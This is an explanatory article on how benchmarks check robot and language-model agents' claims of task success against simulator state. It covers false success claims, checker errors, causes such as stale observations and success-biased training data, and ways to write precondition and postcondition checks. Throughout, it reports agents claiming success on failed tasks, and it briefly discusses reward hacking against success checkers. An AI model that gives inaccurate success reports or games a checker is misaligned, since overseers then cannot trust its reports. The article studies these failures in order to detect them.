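# Checking a robot agent's success claims against simulator ground truth

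## The agent's claim, the checker's verdict and what happened in the scene

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, which includes grasping and moving them, opening and closing them, and fitting parts together. Researchers test much of this work in a physics simulator, a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it move and collide. Trials on physical robots are expensive and hard to repeat in another laboratory, whereas anyone with the code can rerun a simulated trial. Researchers usually report the result as a single number, the success rate. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the primary metric for comparing manipulation policies in simulation.

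"Success" can refer to the agent's claim, the checker's verdict or what happened in the scene, and any two of these can disagree. Suppose a simulated arm is told to "put the cup on the shelf". When the run ends, the program controlling the arm may report that the task is done. Separate code in the benchmark looks up the cup's position and returns success or failure. Whether the cup is actually on the shelf is a third question.

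A *policy* is the program or trained model that chooses the robot's actions. An *agent* is a general-purpose language model that controls a robot through tool calls or programs and decides when to stop. Either may use *skills*, which are reusable behaviours, such as grasping or placing, that a program can call by name. A *rollout* is one recorded run, from reset to end, which many papers call an episode or attempt.

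### What the simulator holds and what the robot can see

At every time step, the simulator holds a full numerical description of the scene, called the *simulator state*. Each object has a pose, which consists of three coordinates for its position and usually four numbers for its orientation. Each joint, such as the robot's elbow or the hinge of a cupboard door, has a value. The state also includes contacts, meaning which bodies touch and how hard. A program can therefore look up how high the cup's base is, whether the base touches the shelf, and whether the robot's fingers still press on the cup's sides. The simulator also keeps commands in this memory, and they are easy to confuse with physical facts. A command to open the gripper appears there immediately, but the fingers need time to move and may jam.

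The robot normally gets little of this beyond readings of its own joints and gripper. Researchers call the hidden remainder *privileged* state. Benchmarks differ in how much they let the tested system see. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) set language-model agents 25 tasks on a simulated two-armed robot. The agents received colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, the camera calibration, the robot's own readings, and a contact signal that shows which finger touches something but not what it touches. They had no depth sensor and no list of object positions. An agent could locate a cup by marking the same point on it in two images taken from different places and triangulating.

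*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 tasks, added depth cameras and an object detector, which found 93% of the objects in 100 annotated frames and located them with errors of 0.5 to 0.7 cm. An error of that size should hardly matter for grasping a cup, but it could well matter for telling whether the cup rests on the shelf or the fingers still hold it just above. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) was not a study of perception, and its household agent has a look-around tool that reads nearby objects and their positions directly from the simulator.

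### From state to a success rate

A *success checker* is code that reads simulator state and returns success or failure. Its output is the *verdict*. A checker for the cup might demand that the cup's centre lie within the outline of the shelf, that its base be no more than 1 cm above the board, and that no finger touch it. Write v = 1 for a verdict of success and v = 0 for failure. Over N rollouts,

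success rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N.

The best system in CodeActionBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model running in the company's Codex command-line tool, passed 55 of 75 attempts (73.3%).

Because the cup moves, evaluators must also decide when to read the checker. The *evaluation window* is the period over which they read it to reach a verdict. In the benchmarks that Song and colleagues examined, the rollout ends as soon as the checker returns success, which is called an *early stop*. Other evaluators look only at the final state, or require the conditions to stay true for a *hold time* of, say, one second.

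Every score and ranking that a benchmark produces depends on its checker, which is written once. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) observe that papers report the checker's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

### Three answers about one cup

The *success claim* is the policy's or agent's report that the task is done. The *outcome* is whether the robot actually fulfilled the instruction in the simulated scene, as a careful person would judge it. No instrument measures the outcome, so Song and colleagues have a person read the instruction and judge the scene as it stood when the benchmark gave its verdict. They do not count what the robot would have done afterwards.

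If the claim is a plain yes or no, the three answers can disagree in six ways.

| Claim | Verdict | Outcome | What happened to the cup | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | failure | failure | It tipped off the shelf after the gripper opened, and the agent did not look again | False success claim |
| failure | success | success | It stands on the shelf, but the arm blocks the camera and the agent gives up | Underclaim |
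| success | success | failure | It hangs in jammed fingers above the shelf; the checker reads only the open command and the horizontal distance | Phantom success and false success claim |
| failure | success | failure | The same, except that the agent notices the cup in the gripper | Phantom success |
| success | failure | success | It stands at the left end of the shelf; the checker demands the middle | Silent failure |
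| failure | failure | success | The same, except that the agent cannot see the cup and gives up | Silent failure and underclaim |

An agent makes a *false success claim* when it claims success on a failed rollout, and an *underclaim* when it reports failure on a rollout that succeeded. A *phantom success* occurs when the checker returns a verdict of success on a rollout that did not fulfil the instruction, and a *silent failure* occurs when it returns a verdict of failure on one that did.

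Song and colleagues staged nearly the same thing as the jammed fingers in an existing benchmark. The task was to place an object on a stand. The checker accepted any state in which the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both gripper commands were "open". It did not check the object's height or whether it touched the stand. Their test program grasped a computer mouse, carried it over the stand, lifted it and commanded the gripper to open. One physics step later the checker returned success, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand. In their example of a silent failure, the task was to pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The robot did so, but the checker returned failure because it also required both bottles to be at the centre of the table.

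Having a person judge every rollout is slow, so studies of agents' claims generally compare the claim with the checker's verdict and treat the verdict as the outcome. This works when the checker is right, but its errors distort the comparison in predictable ways. If the checker passes a failed rollout (a phantom success), a false claim of success looks true and an honest report of failure looks like an underclaim. If it fails a successful rollout (a silent failure), a true claim of success looks false and an underclaim looks like an accurate report of failure.

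Terminology varies across the literature. Lyu and colleagues call a false success claim an "overclaim". *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) uses "silent" for failures that the robot has logged as successes, which is close to the reverse of what Song and colleagues mean by a silent failure. The table uses Song and colleagues' terms.

None of these names identifies a cause. A false claim or a phantom success is not necessarily *reward hacking*, which means that optimisation has produced a high score on a reward or check without achieving what it was meant to measure. Reward hacking is a reasonable suspicion once somebody optimises on the checker's verdict. Wan and colleagues describe a training method that does this, SimpleVLA-RL, whose only reward is the simulator's success check. But a policy that was never trained on a checker can still happen to reach a state that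 the checker wrongly accepts.

### The forms a claim takes

The least ambiguous claim is a field that can hold only true or false. In CodeActionBench, the agent ends its attempt by calling a function named "done" with a written report and a Boolean value called "success_claim". The agent is told to call the function when the task is complete or when it cannot proceed, so the call alone is not a claim of success. The benchmark records the claim and never shows the agent the verdict. Some attempts end without a claim, which is different from admitting failure. The counts that Lyu and colleagues give add up to 354 such attempts out of 675, nearly all of them cut off by a limit on tool calls or time.

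A written final report carries more information but is harder to score. "The cup should now be on the shelf" might be a claim or a hope. The household agent of Shaji and colleagues ends each task with a report containing both a status, which records whether the agent believes it succeeded, and a prose summary of what it did. In their published run, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet put away three items and reported the status "success", and a check of the simulated world confirmed this. The report then goes into a memory that the agent can search before later tasks, so a false report could mislead it again. Outside robotics, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" for language-model agents as a mismatch between the agent's claim in words and the state of its software environment. The researchers found the same mismatch when they read an explicit status field instead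 of the prose, so misreading the prose is not the only cause.

A skill's return value is a claim about one step. In the system of Shaji and colleagues, the grabbing and placing skills each return success or failure. Placing succeeds if the arm reaches the chosen spot, the spot is free and the robot is holding something. The last two are *preconditions*, conditions that must hold before a skill may start. A *postcondition* must hold afterwards for the skill to count as done, such as the cup resting on the shelf with no finger on it. None of the three tests for placing checks where the object comes to rest. An agent that concludes the cup is on the shelf because every call returned "success" is treating completed motions as proof of a completed task. Lyu and colleagues found failed tasks that contained successfully completed motions, and Bai and colleagues conclude that checking individual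 actions does not guarantee that the task is complete.

Many robots report success without a language model, using a simple routine that checks the recorded joint motion and sets a flag when the run seems to have gone as planned. Bedi built a stand-in for such a routine in a simulator with two arms and two tasks, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg in a socket. The flag used only the robot's internal readings. Bedi compared it with a result based on the object's pose relative to its target, which was not available to the flag. Of the 500 flagged successes kept for each task, 238 were false in the cube task (47.6%) and 159 in the peg task (31.8%). These shares don't estimate field rates, because Bedi shifted the objects and varied their friction to provoke failures, and made the flag crude by design. They do show that a plausible arm motion may reveal little about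 the object.

### Systems that make no claim and systems that must decide to stop

Most of the policies on simulated leaderboards are *vision-language-action models*, which Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, define as neural policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Unless somebody adds a separate success detector, such a policy never reports that it has finished a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. Under an early stop it doesn't need to, because the benchmark ends the rollout as soon as the checker passes or the time runs out. The policy therefore cannot overclaim, and only the checker's errors can distort its score.

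In RUIBench, a language-model agent's episode ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of turns or of its 30 minutes, even if it reached the goal earlier. Bai and colleagues determine success afterwards from the execution logs and withhold the result from the agent, so the agent has to judge for itself when to stop. It may put the cup on the shelf, fail to notice, and knock it down when reaching for it again, or it may stop too early, with the cup on its side.

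Success rates for agents and trained policies are therefore not directly comparable, even on tasks that look the same. CodeActionBench takes its tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for trained policies that records success once the conditions hold during the run. Lyu and colleagues instead score 21 of their 25 tasks on the final state, so their agents have to reach the goal and leave it undisturbed. If a cup stood on the shelf for a moment and then rolled off, the run could count as a success under RoboTwin's rule but would fail under the final-state rule.

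### What simulator state is the truth about

Roboticists call simulator state *ground truth* because nobody has to measure it. The simulator computes the next moment of the scene from this state, so the cup's pose in memory is its actual pose in the scene, with no camera error. Wan and colleagues point out that checks of this kind are confined to simulation, because a physics engine gives an object's exact pose while perception only estimates it. Success on hardware has to be checked another way.

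The simulator gives the exact state of the scene, but the instruction can still be ambiguous. "Put the cup on the shelf" leaves open whether the cup must stand upright, how near the edge is too near, and whether the gripper has to let go. Whoever writes the checker turns these into numerical conditions, and a poor choice can make the verdict wrong even when the measurements are exact. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of the OpenRUA agent system in which about a quarter of the failed episodes involved a success condition that was not in the instruction or a check that contradicted it.

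A check against simulator ground truth also doesn't show what would happen in the physical world. The difference between how a program behaves in simulation and how it behaves on a robot is called the *sim-to-real gap*, and simplifications in the simulator widen it. The robot arm in the simulated household of Shaji and colleagues has no working fingers, so the simulator attaches a mug to the arm's tip when the tip comes close enough. "The robot is holding the mug" is then true in the scene, but this doesn't show whether real fingers would have kept their grip. Errors in the simulated physics can also affect results. Song and colleagues report that an earlier audit, SimuGuard, traced false contacts in RoboTwin to a single constant in the physics engine, and that success on tasks involving containers rose after the auditors corrected it.

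## Why a robot can report success when the task has failed

A robot's software infers success from the commands it sent, its sensor readings, earlier camera images and its interpretation of the instruction. If any of these is wrong or out of date, the success claim can be false even though the reasoning looks sound. Gaps in the training data may also contribute, and a single rollout can have several of these causes.

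None of the causes requires an incentive to deceive, though training can add an incentive to claim success. Bedi's success flag is a fixed rule with no incentives, yet it marked hundreds of failed rollouts as successful. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot tasks, found that some models often declared a failed task complete, and attributed this to the models misjudging the final state in the camera views.

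### The report describes the command and not its effect

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, misses the handle by 2 cm and closes its gripper on air. The function that closes the gripper still returns without an error, because the controller accepted the command and the fingers moved. An agent that relies on this return value will report that it is holding the cup. The rest of the plan may also run without an error, since the robot can move its gripper to the shelf and open it there whether or not it is holding the cup.

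Releasing an object can go wrong in the same way. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) warns its agents, which control a robot through tool calls, that a "fully open" command does not prove that a wide object has come free of the fingers. If the object is still wedged there, the withdrawing arm will carry it away. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve a gripper, in which an agent may walk up to a seat and issue a "sit" action without ending up seated.

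An agent can easily mistake a computed value for a measurement. If a program stores a cup's position relative to the gripper at the moment of grasping, then calculates the cup's location from the arm's position, the cup will seem to travel with the arm even after it has fallen to the floor. *Skill2Real* (2026) is a system in which agents learn robot skills in simulation, and its developers' instructions to the agents include a warning that such stored geometry does not prove the robot still holds the object. The warning shows that the developers consider the mistake worth guarding against, but not how often it happens.

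The gap between the gripper's fingers can show that a grasp is empty. If a cup's handle is 1.5 cm thick and the fingers have closed completely, nothing is between them. A gap of 1.5 cm suggests that they are holding the handle, though they may have caught something else. *Real2Gym* (2026), which gives agents written instructions for controlling robots, therefore has them inspect both the camera images and the measured gripper state before lifting. An evaluator with access to the simulator state can check whether the fingers touch the cup and whether the cup rises with them.

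### The sensors behind the report cannot see the object

*Proprioception* is a robot's sense of its own joints and gripper. A program can use it to confirm that the arm followed the right path, but the peg in the robot's fingers may still have ended up beside the hole. Bedi's study of the cube and peg tasks on ALOHA, a simulated two-armed robot, measured how often proprioception would reveal such a failure after the robot had logged a success.

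Bedi produced physical failures in some runs by randomly changing the scene before a scripted controller performed each task, rather than by changing labels. In the cube task, these changes moved the object by up to about 1.5 cm and turned it by up to 15 degrees; in the peg task, the limits were 0.5 cm and 5 degrees. Friction ranged from 0.15 to 0.9 in both. In most failed cube runs, the cube ended up in the wrong place, and in a few the robot dropped it. In every failed peg run, the peg was left unseated.

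According to simulator state, 47.6% of the flagged runs in the cube task and 31.8% in the peg task were false successes. Bedi then trained two kinds of detector to find them. Neither detector had access to simulator state. The joint detector used 39 statistics of joint velocity over the whole run: the root-mean-square value, peak and standard deviation for each of the 12 arm joints and for all of them together. The image detector used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels in the final camera frame, where a program located the object by its colour. On 150 runs held back from training for each task, the detectors performed as follows:

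| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Genuine successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint readings | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Peg insertion | Joint readings | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 93.8% | 99.0% |

The peg task shows that proprioception can miss failures. The published rates correspond to 48 false successes among the 150 test runs, of which the joint detector caught 31. It also rejected 19 of the 102 genuine successes. The runs it approved would therefore include 17 failures out of 100, compared with 3 out of 104 for the image detector.

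In the cube task the joint readings look almost as good as the images. Bedi explains that a failed transfer changes the load on the arm, which alters the arm's motion, and regards these as ordinary execution failures that a loose flag had mislabelled. Bedi also warns against relying on the joint figures, because the simulator had no sensor noise. In the first 100 time steps of the cube task, the average joint-velocity feature was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. Statisticians often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

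d = (0.8608 − 0.8598) / s ≈ 0.99, so s ≈ 0.001.

A d near 1 normally counts as a large effect, but here it is large only because runs in a noiseless simulator are nearly identical. If the encoders, which measure joint angles, added noise with a spread of 0.01 to this feature, the total spread would be about 0.01 and d would fall to about 0.1, which is of little use to a detector. The gap in the next 100 steps is wider (0.2002 against 0.1929), so noise might not hide every difference. Bedi still treats 97% and 65% as optimistic upper bounds.

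The peg result also depends on the controller, which steers towards the peg's true position. The arm's path therefore contains information about where the peg was, which correlates with whether the insertion worked. A learned policy might leave different information in the path. The study also covers only two tasks, one random seed and one or two types of failure per task. Image detection was easy because the detector looked for an object of known colour in clean rendered frames.

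A camera helps only if the software behind the claim uses its images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReViP* on a physical robot controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model that receives both camera images and joint readings. They made the gripper close too early near a cup, so that the joint readings resembled a grasp while the images showed that the cup was not in the gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot moved on to the goal without the cup. When the researchers set the joint readings to zero, it did so in only 17 of 50 trials and otherwise returned to the cup, but success in normal runs fell from 70% to 40%. The policy has no "done" signal, so Li and colleagues infer that it has declared completion when its actions stop changing much. Their experiment therefore shows that the robot acted as if it held the cup, but doesn't measure explicit claims.

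### The report rests on an old observation

A robot agent can report success on a failed task when it relies on an outdated observation. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf and takes a picture of it, then pushes in a box that knocks the cup off the far end. If the agent bases its final report on the picture, it will claim success. In RUIBench, Bai and colleagues found that agents made most of their false claims without taking another observation.

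*WorldLines* (2026), a benchmark for household agents that work over long periods, includes a memory system that tracks how far the robot can trust each stored fact. A fact that the robot observed directly stays "fresh" as long as nothing relevant has happened since. It becomes "stale" or "uncertain" if a later event out of the robot's sight could have changed it. Under this rule, if anything, including the robot's own arm, could have moved the cup since the robot last saw it, the agent needs a new image before it reports.

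In the household agent of Shaji and colleagues, no program updates a record of the world after the robot grabs or places something, so the language model has to keep track in its own context. Some models refused to start the second task, swapping a mug and a cube, because they treated it as already done. One model, Qwen3 Coder, became slightly worse at the swap as the system accumulated saved reports. Shaji and colleagues suspect that some of the reports recorded false successes, though they did not test this separately.

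A new observation doesn't always correct an old belief. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied 100 cases in ALFWorld, a text-only household environment, in which an agent's reasoning had ignored what it had just observed. They probed the agent's beliefs with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the key currently in the box?". For each question q and history h, they took the difference between the model's scores for the two answers and subtracted the same difference with an empty history ∅, which removes any general leaning towards yes or no:

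β = [score(yes | h, q) − score(no | h, q)] − [score(yes | ∅, q) − score(no | ∅, q)].

They then multiplied β by +1 if the true answer was yes and by −1 if it was no, so a positive value meant a correct belief. The value was close to zero before the agent acted. After the action, but before the agent saw the result, it became strongly negative, which meant the agent had already formed a firm, wrong belief about what its action had done. The observation raised the value slightly but left it below zero. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the beliefs became correct and the agents completed more tasks.

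Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. It could explain why a robot that expects a grasp to work overlooks an image of the cup on the floor, but the evidence comes from text. The researchers also chose cases in which the agent had already neglected an observation, and the error doesn't always lead an agent to believe it has succeeded. In their leading example, an agent sees a knife but keeps searching for one. A partial remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects, compare this with the observation and restate its belief. Prompts of this kind raised DeepSeek V3.2's task success by 0.7 to 8 percentage points across three text environments.

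### The report was true and then stopped being true

An agent stacks three blocks, looks at the tower and reports success. The top block is still rocking, and two seconds later the tower falls. The agent read a current image correctly, and its report was accurate at the time. Catching the failure requires either looking at the tower again after it falls or checking that the blocks have come to rest before the agent reports.

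Long tasks give earlier results more time to come undone. Huang and colleagues observed agents that achieved early subgoals and then lost control of the object. Their definition of success shows why a list of completed steps is not enough. If a task has conditions g₁ to g_K and the run ends in state s_T, then

success = 1 if g₁(s_T), g₂(s_T), …, g_K(s_T) all hold, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that ticks off each subgoal as it reaches it has checked only that each condition held at some point. Suppose the task is to put a cup and a plate on a shelf. The robot places the cup and ticks off that subgoal, then knocks the cup to the floor while placing the plate. Both subgoals are ticked off, but the cup is not on the shelf at the end.

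More detailed messages from the skills can help to show when an object was lost. *ChunkAct* (2026) gives a language-model planner skills made up of several motions, with separate exit codes for a failed grasp and for an object lost during the lift, the carry or the descent. Another code means that the robot released the object but could not confirm the result. If a skill returned only "grasp succeeded", the planner would have no reason to look for a cup that slipped out halfway to the shelf.

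The *ReViP* tests by Li and colleagues include five simulated tasks in which the object drops at a fixed point in the run, and the robot has to notice the drop and pick the object up again. The π0 policy succeeded in 37.6% of runs on average, ranging from 20% to 78% depending on the task. In one run it continued towards the goal after a bottle had slipped from its gripper. A version that also received a description of the current scene from a separate vision-language model averaged 62.4%. In some of the failed runs, the robot may have noticed the drop but been unable to recover, so these figures don't measure how often the policy overlooked it.

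### The agent misread the task

An agent receives an instruction to move a book to "the large comfortable lounging spot", takes this to mean the armchair, and puts the book there. It then takes a new, sharp image and correctly confirms that the book is on the armchair. If the instruction meant the sofa, this check repeats the original mistake, and more images of the book on the armchair won't reveal it.

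*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that set out to find an armchair when the benchmark required a sofa, and in another case proposed to pick up a sponge when told to fetch a "sports object". Huang and colleagues describe an object placed on the outer part of a bathroom fixture when the goal was its basin. These errors differ in severity. A sponge is plainly not a sports object, but a careful person might accept an armchair as a comfortable place to lounge, in which case the fault lies in the instruction or the success condition. Reading an instruction literally can also lead a model to report failure. When told to put all the objects away in the shelf, many of the models tested by Shaji and colleagues tried to move the television and reported that they couldn't grab it, although they had put away the three objects that counted.

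A second check on the robot's success claim helps less if it relies on the same interpretation of the task. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that a verifier may depend on the same evidence as the system it judges. One method it describes has the verifier write down its success criteria before looking at the run. This stops the verifier from adjusting the criteria to fit what the robot did, but it won't help if the verifier, like the robot, takes "lounging spot" to mean the armchair. Huang and colleagues found that self-review sometimes even reversed correct judgments.

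Someone other than the agent must decide what the instruction requires before a misreading can be detected. If the evaluator has specified the sofa as the target beforehand, a program can look up which piece of furniture the book is on. It also helps if the agent describes its goal, because an evaluator can spot the mistake in "the book is on the armchair" but not in "task complete".

### The training data contain few failures

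Many robot policies learn by *imitation*: they train on recorded demonstrations to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each situation. If every recording ends well, the data contain no dropped cup followed by a second attempt, and no image of a failed task labeled "failed". A policy trained on such data would probably carry on as usual after dropping a cup. A success detector trained on the same data would probably approve almost anything, because always answering "success" fits the data perfectly.

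Singhi and colleagues write that standard datasets for these agents contain only successful demonstrations, while *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes the data as heavily biased towards success. Failures can also be mislabelled as successes. Bedi points out that such a run becomes a positive training example, so a policy learns to imitate it.

The best evidence about the effect concerns *world models*, which predict what will happen if a robot carries out a given sequence of actions. *MiraBench* (2026) reports that one such model, when instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton, generated a video of a clean lift. The paper attributes this to a preference for success learned from the training data. That explanation is plausible, but the paper does not confirm it by changing the data.

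In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the data by taking successful demonstrations and altering the actions from a chosen moment on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then executed the altered actions to check whether they failed. In a test with a physical arm moving a cup, a world model whose last round of training used only successes predicted a success-like ending for 27 of 30 failing action sequences. When the training also included failures, the number fell to 10. The measure compares the predicted final image with recorded images of success and failure, and it probably exaggerates the problem. In the first half of the test, human raters saw success in none of the 15 predictions from the model trained with failures, while the measure had counted 6.

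The results in simulation complicate the simple explanation. The official training data for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, already included some failures, yet a model trained on them rated about 80% of 484 failing sequences as likely successes. Showing it the existing failures more often barely changed this (78.3%). Adding the altered demonstrations reduced the share to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the type of failure might matter. Suppose the data contain only one action a = π(x) for each situation x. For any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, there is another that ignores it,

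h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

and that fits the data exactly as well. Nothing in the data then forces the model to learn that a different action in the same situation would have failed. The result shows that such a model is possible, and leaves open whether training produces one. There is also a counterexample to any general bias towards success. On LIBERO's long tasks, the models rated only 2.5% of the failing sequences as likely successes, but they also predicted failure for about 99% of the successful ones.

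Applying these findings to success claims is still conjecture. A world model predicts the result of an action, whereas a claim reports what has already happened, and none of these studies trained the same agent with and without failures and then counted its false claims. Singhi and colleagues came closest, using a second copy of a small vision-language model to judge each action that a household agent proposed. Without special training, the judge did not help. The agent completed 64% of its tasks with the judge and 65% alone. After the judge was trained on a balanced set of correct actions and invented mistakes, the agent completed 71%. But this training also familiarised the judge with the benchmark's tasks, and they report no judge trained on correct actions alone, so the gain may not come entirely from the mistakes. The explanation is weaker still for general-purpose language models, because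 most of their training data is not robot demonstrations.

An evaluator can test for the problem without knowing what was in the training data. They can stage pairs of runs that begin the same way but end with the cup on the shelf in one and on the floor in the other, then compare the reports. If the policy or detector assigns the same confidence to success in both, its report contains no information about where the cup ended up.

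## Writing preconditions and postconditions that a program can check

Before a program can test whether a cup is on a shelf, somebody has to define "on the shelf" using quantities the simulator stores, such as heights, angles and contact forces. A common way to do this is to write a contract for each skill that lists its preconditions and postconditions.

### From program proofs to robot skills

The idea comes from computer science. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare proposed a way to prove that a program does what its author intends. In the notation that programmers now use, his statements have the form

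{P} program {Q}.

The notation {P} program {Q} means that if the precondition P is true when the program starts, and the program finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end. For example, {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4} means that if x starts as 3, adding 1 makes it 4. Nobody has to run the program to check this, because the rules of the programming language determine the result.

Planning researchers applied the same idea to actions. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, describes each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), from 1998, gave planners a common format for these descriptions. BEHAVIOR, a family of simulated household benchmarks, defines tasks by their initial and goal conditions in its own language, BDDL. A goal might be that a radio is switched on,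 and simulator code checks whether the radio's current state satisfies it.

A robot skill acts on physical objects, so no rule can guarantee its result. The rule "if the cup is between the fingers and the gripper closes, the robot holds the cup" is only a prediction, and it fails when the cup is slippery. An evaluator therefore has to test the postcondition every time the skill runs. The test needs tolerances, since the base of a cup never sits at exactly 1.2 m. It also has to account for side effects. A robot's elbow can sweep a plate off the table while its hand performs the task correctly, whereas a STRIPS planner assumes that an action changes only the facts in its description. The scene also keeps changing after the skill returns, so the evaluator has to decide how long the postcondition must hold.

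Hoare's statement applies only to programs that finish, which matters for learned skills. The household agent in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language-action policies as its skills, and these give no reliable stop signal. Each skill call therefore specifies a step limit and how often to check for completion, along with the skill's name, the objects, the instruction and the expected postcondition.

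### A rule for the whole task

A task needs its own test, even if every skill already has one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection*, use language-model agents to generate household tasks. Their record of each task includes the initial conditions, a completion predicate G and execution constraints C. (A predicate is a test that returns true or false.) For a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, G and C can be combined into one rule:

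S = 1[G(s_T) and C(s_t) for every t from 0 to T].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the cup task, G could be that the cup stands on the shelf, and C that no other object falls to the floor. A robot that knocks a plate to the floor and breaks it, then places the cup on the shelf, satisfies G but violates C, so S = 0.

The evaluator has to test C throughout the rollout because the final state may not show that a violation occurred. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), Holiday Robotics' framework for simulating factory work, includes a task in which a robot loads and operates a press. The task counts a violation if the robot's hand is inside the die while the ram is away from its home position. By the end of the rollout, the hand is out of the die and the ram is back in its home position, so the final state looks the same as after a safe rollout.

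A task can fail even when every skill passes its own test. A skill can undo an earlier result or break a constraint that its postcondition doesn't include. The plan may leave out a step, or the robot may place the blue cup when it was told to place the red one. To prevent this last error, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tie each role in a task to a specific object in the simulator, so that the instruction and the completion test refer to the same cup.

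In one run that Rui and colleagues published, the robot had to bring in wood. The system counted 15 of its 16 skill attempts as successes, but the BDDL goal was false at the end. A person who watched the videos credited the robot with very little progress. The published mean (10.3%) and standard deviation (4.4 points) over three runs of this task imply that the runs completed one, one and two of the 13 steps in the reference plan. Some of the 15 successes may have been repeated movements or steps outside that plan, and others may have been failures that the system miscounted. The run included only ten calls to the system's verifier, so at least five of the successes had no separate verdict.

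Scoring each step as well as the whole task shows how far a robot got. *SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated laboratory work and counts a step only if the robot has completed the steps it depends on. In a four-step task that involved carrying and mixing, the π0.5 policy completed 42.5% of the steps on average but never finished the task. The two scores can also rank policies differently. Over ten tasks, the ACT policy finished more tasks than π0.5 (49.7% against 45.0%) but completed fewer steps (59.4% against 61.4%).

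### A worked example: grasp a cup, then place it on a shelf

Suppose a cup that weighs 0.3 kg and is 8 cm wide stands on a table, and the top of the shelf board is 1.2 m above the floor. The listed thresholds are examples, because suitable values depend on the object, the robot and the instruction.

| Skill and time | Clause | Illustrative test | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, before | Cup reachable | The arm has a collision-free path to a grasp on the cup | The robot stands too far away and closes its gripper on air |
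| Grasp, before | Gripper empty | Nothing touches the fingers, which are at least 9 cm apart | The gripper still holds a spoon and pushes the cup over |
| Grasp, after | Cup lifted | The cup's lowest point is at least 5 cm above the table | The fingers slid off the cup as the arm rose |
| Grasp, after | Cup held | Each finger presses on the cup with at least 0.5 N | The cup is balanced on top of the closed gripper |
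| Grasp, after | No other support | Only the fingers touch the cup | The cup leans on a jug that carries part of its weight |
| Grasp, after | Upright | The cup tilts by at most 10° | The cup hangs at an angle and will land on its rim |
| Place, before | Cup held | The four tests above still pass | The cup slipped out on the way to the shelf |
| Place, before | Shelf reachable | The arm has a path to a free spot on the board | The robot lets go in front of the shelf |
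| Place, after | On the board | The cup's centre is at least 4 cm inside the board's edges | The cup overhangs the edge |
| Place, after | Height | The cup's lowest point is within 1 cm of the board's top | The cup stands on a lower board of the same shelf unit |
| Place, after | Support contact | The shelf unit pushes up on the cup with at least 2.4 N, about 80% of its weight | The gripper has released the cup, which is still falling |
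| Place, after | No finger force | The fingers press on the cup with less than 0.05 N | The fingers still grip the cup and will drag it away |
| Place, after | Upright | The cup tilts by at most 10° | The cup lies on its side |

In each of the last five rows, the failure passes the other four tests. For example, a cup on its side can lie well inside the edges, touch the board at the right height and rest its full weight on it, free of the fingers. Without the last clause, the checker would accept this state. An evaluator can decide whether a clause is necessary by looking for a bad state that only that clause rejects.

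The tilt test takes one line of arithmetic. Most simulators store an object's orientation as a quaternion, four numbers (w, x, y, z) that describe a rotation. If the cup's axis points straight up when the quaternion is (1, 0, 0, 0), then the vertical part of the axis is

u = 1 − 2(x² + y²), and the tilt is arccos(u).

A cup with the orientation (0.9986, 0.0523, 0, 0) has u = 0.9945, a tilt of 6°, so it passes the 10° limit (u = 0.985). Turning the cup about its own axis doesn't affect u, so the handle may point anywhere. A checker that compared the whole orientation with a target would reject an upright cup whose handle faced the wrong way, which would be a silent failure unless the instruction mentioned the handle.

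The finger test uses the contact force, not the command to open the gripper. The computer mouse that Song and colleagues held above its stand would have failed this test, along with the height and contact tests.

A measured value can be too high as well as too low. The grasp contract above has a minimum finger force but no maximum, so it would accept a grip that crushes the cup. *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its collection of simulated robot tasks, three of the strongest language-model agents pressed a button past its 3.5 mm of travel, with forces of 70 to 138 N. A test that only required the button to be pressed at least 3 mm would pass all three.

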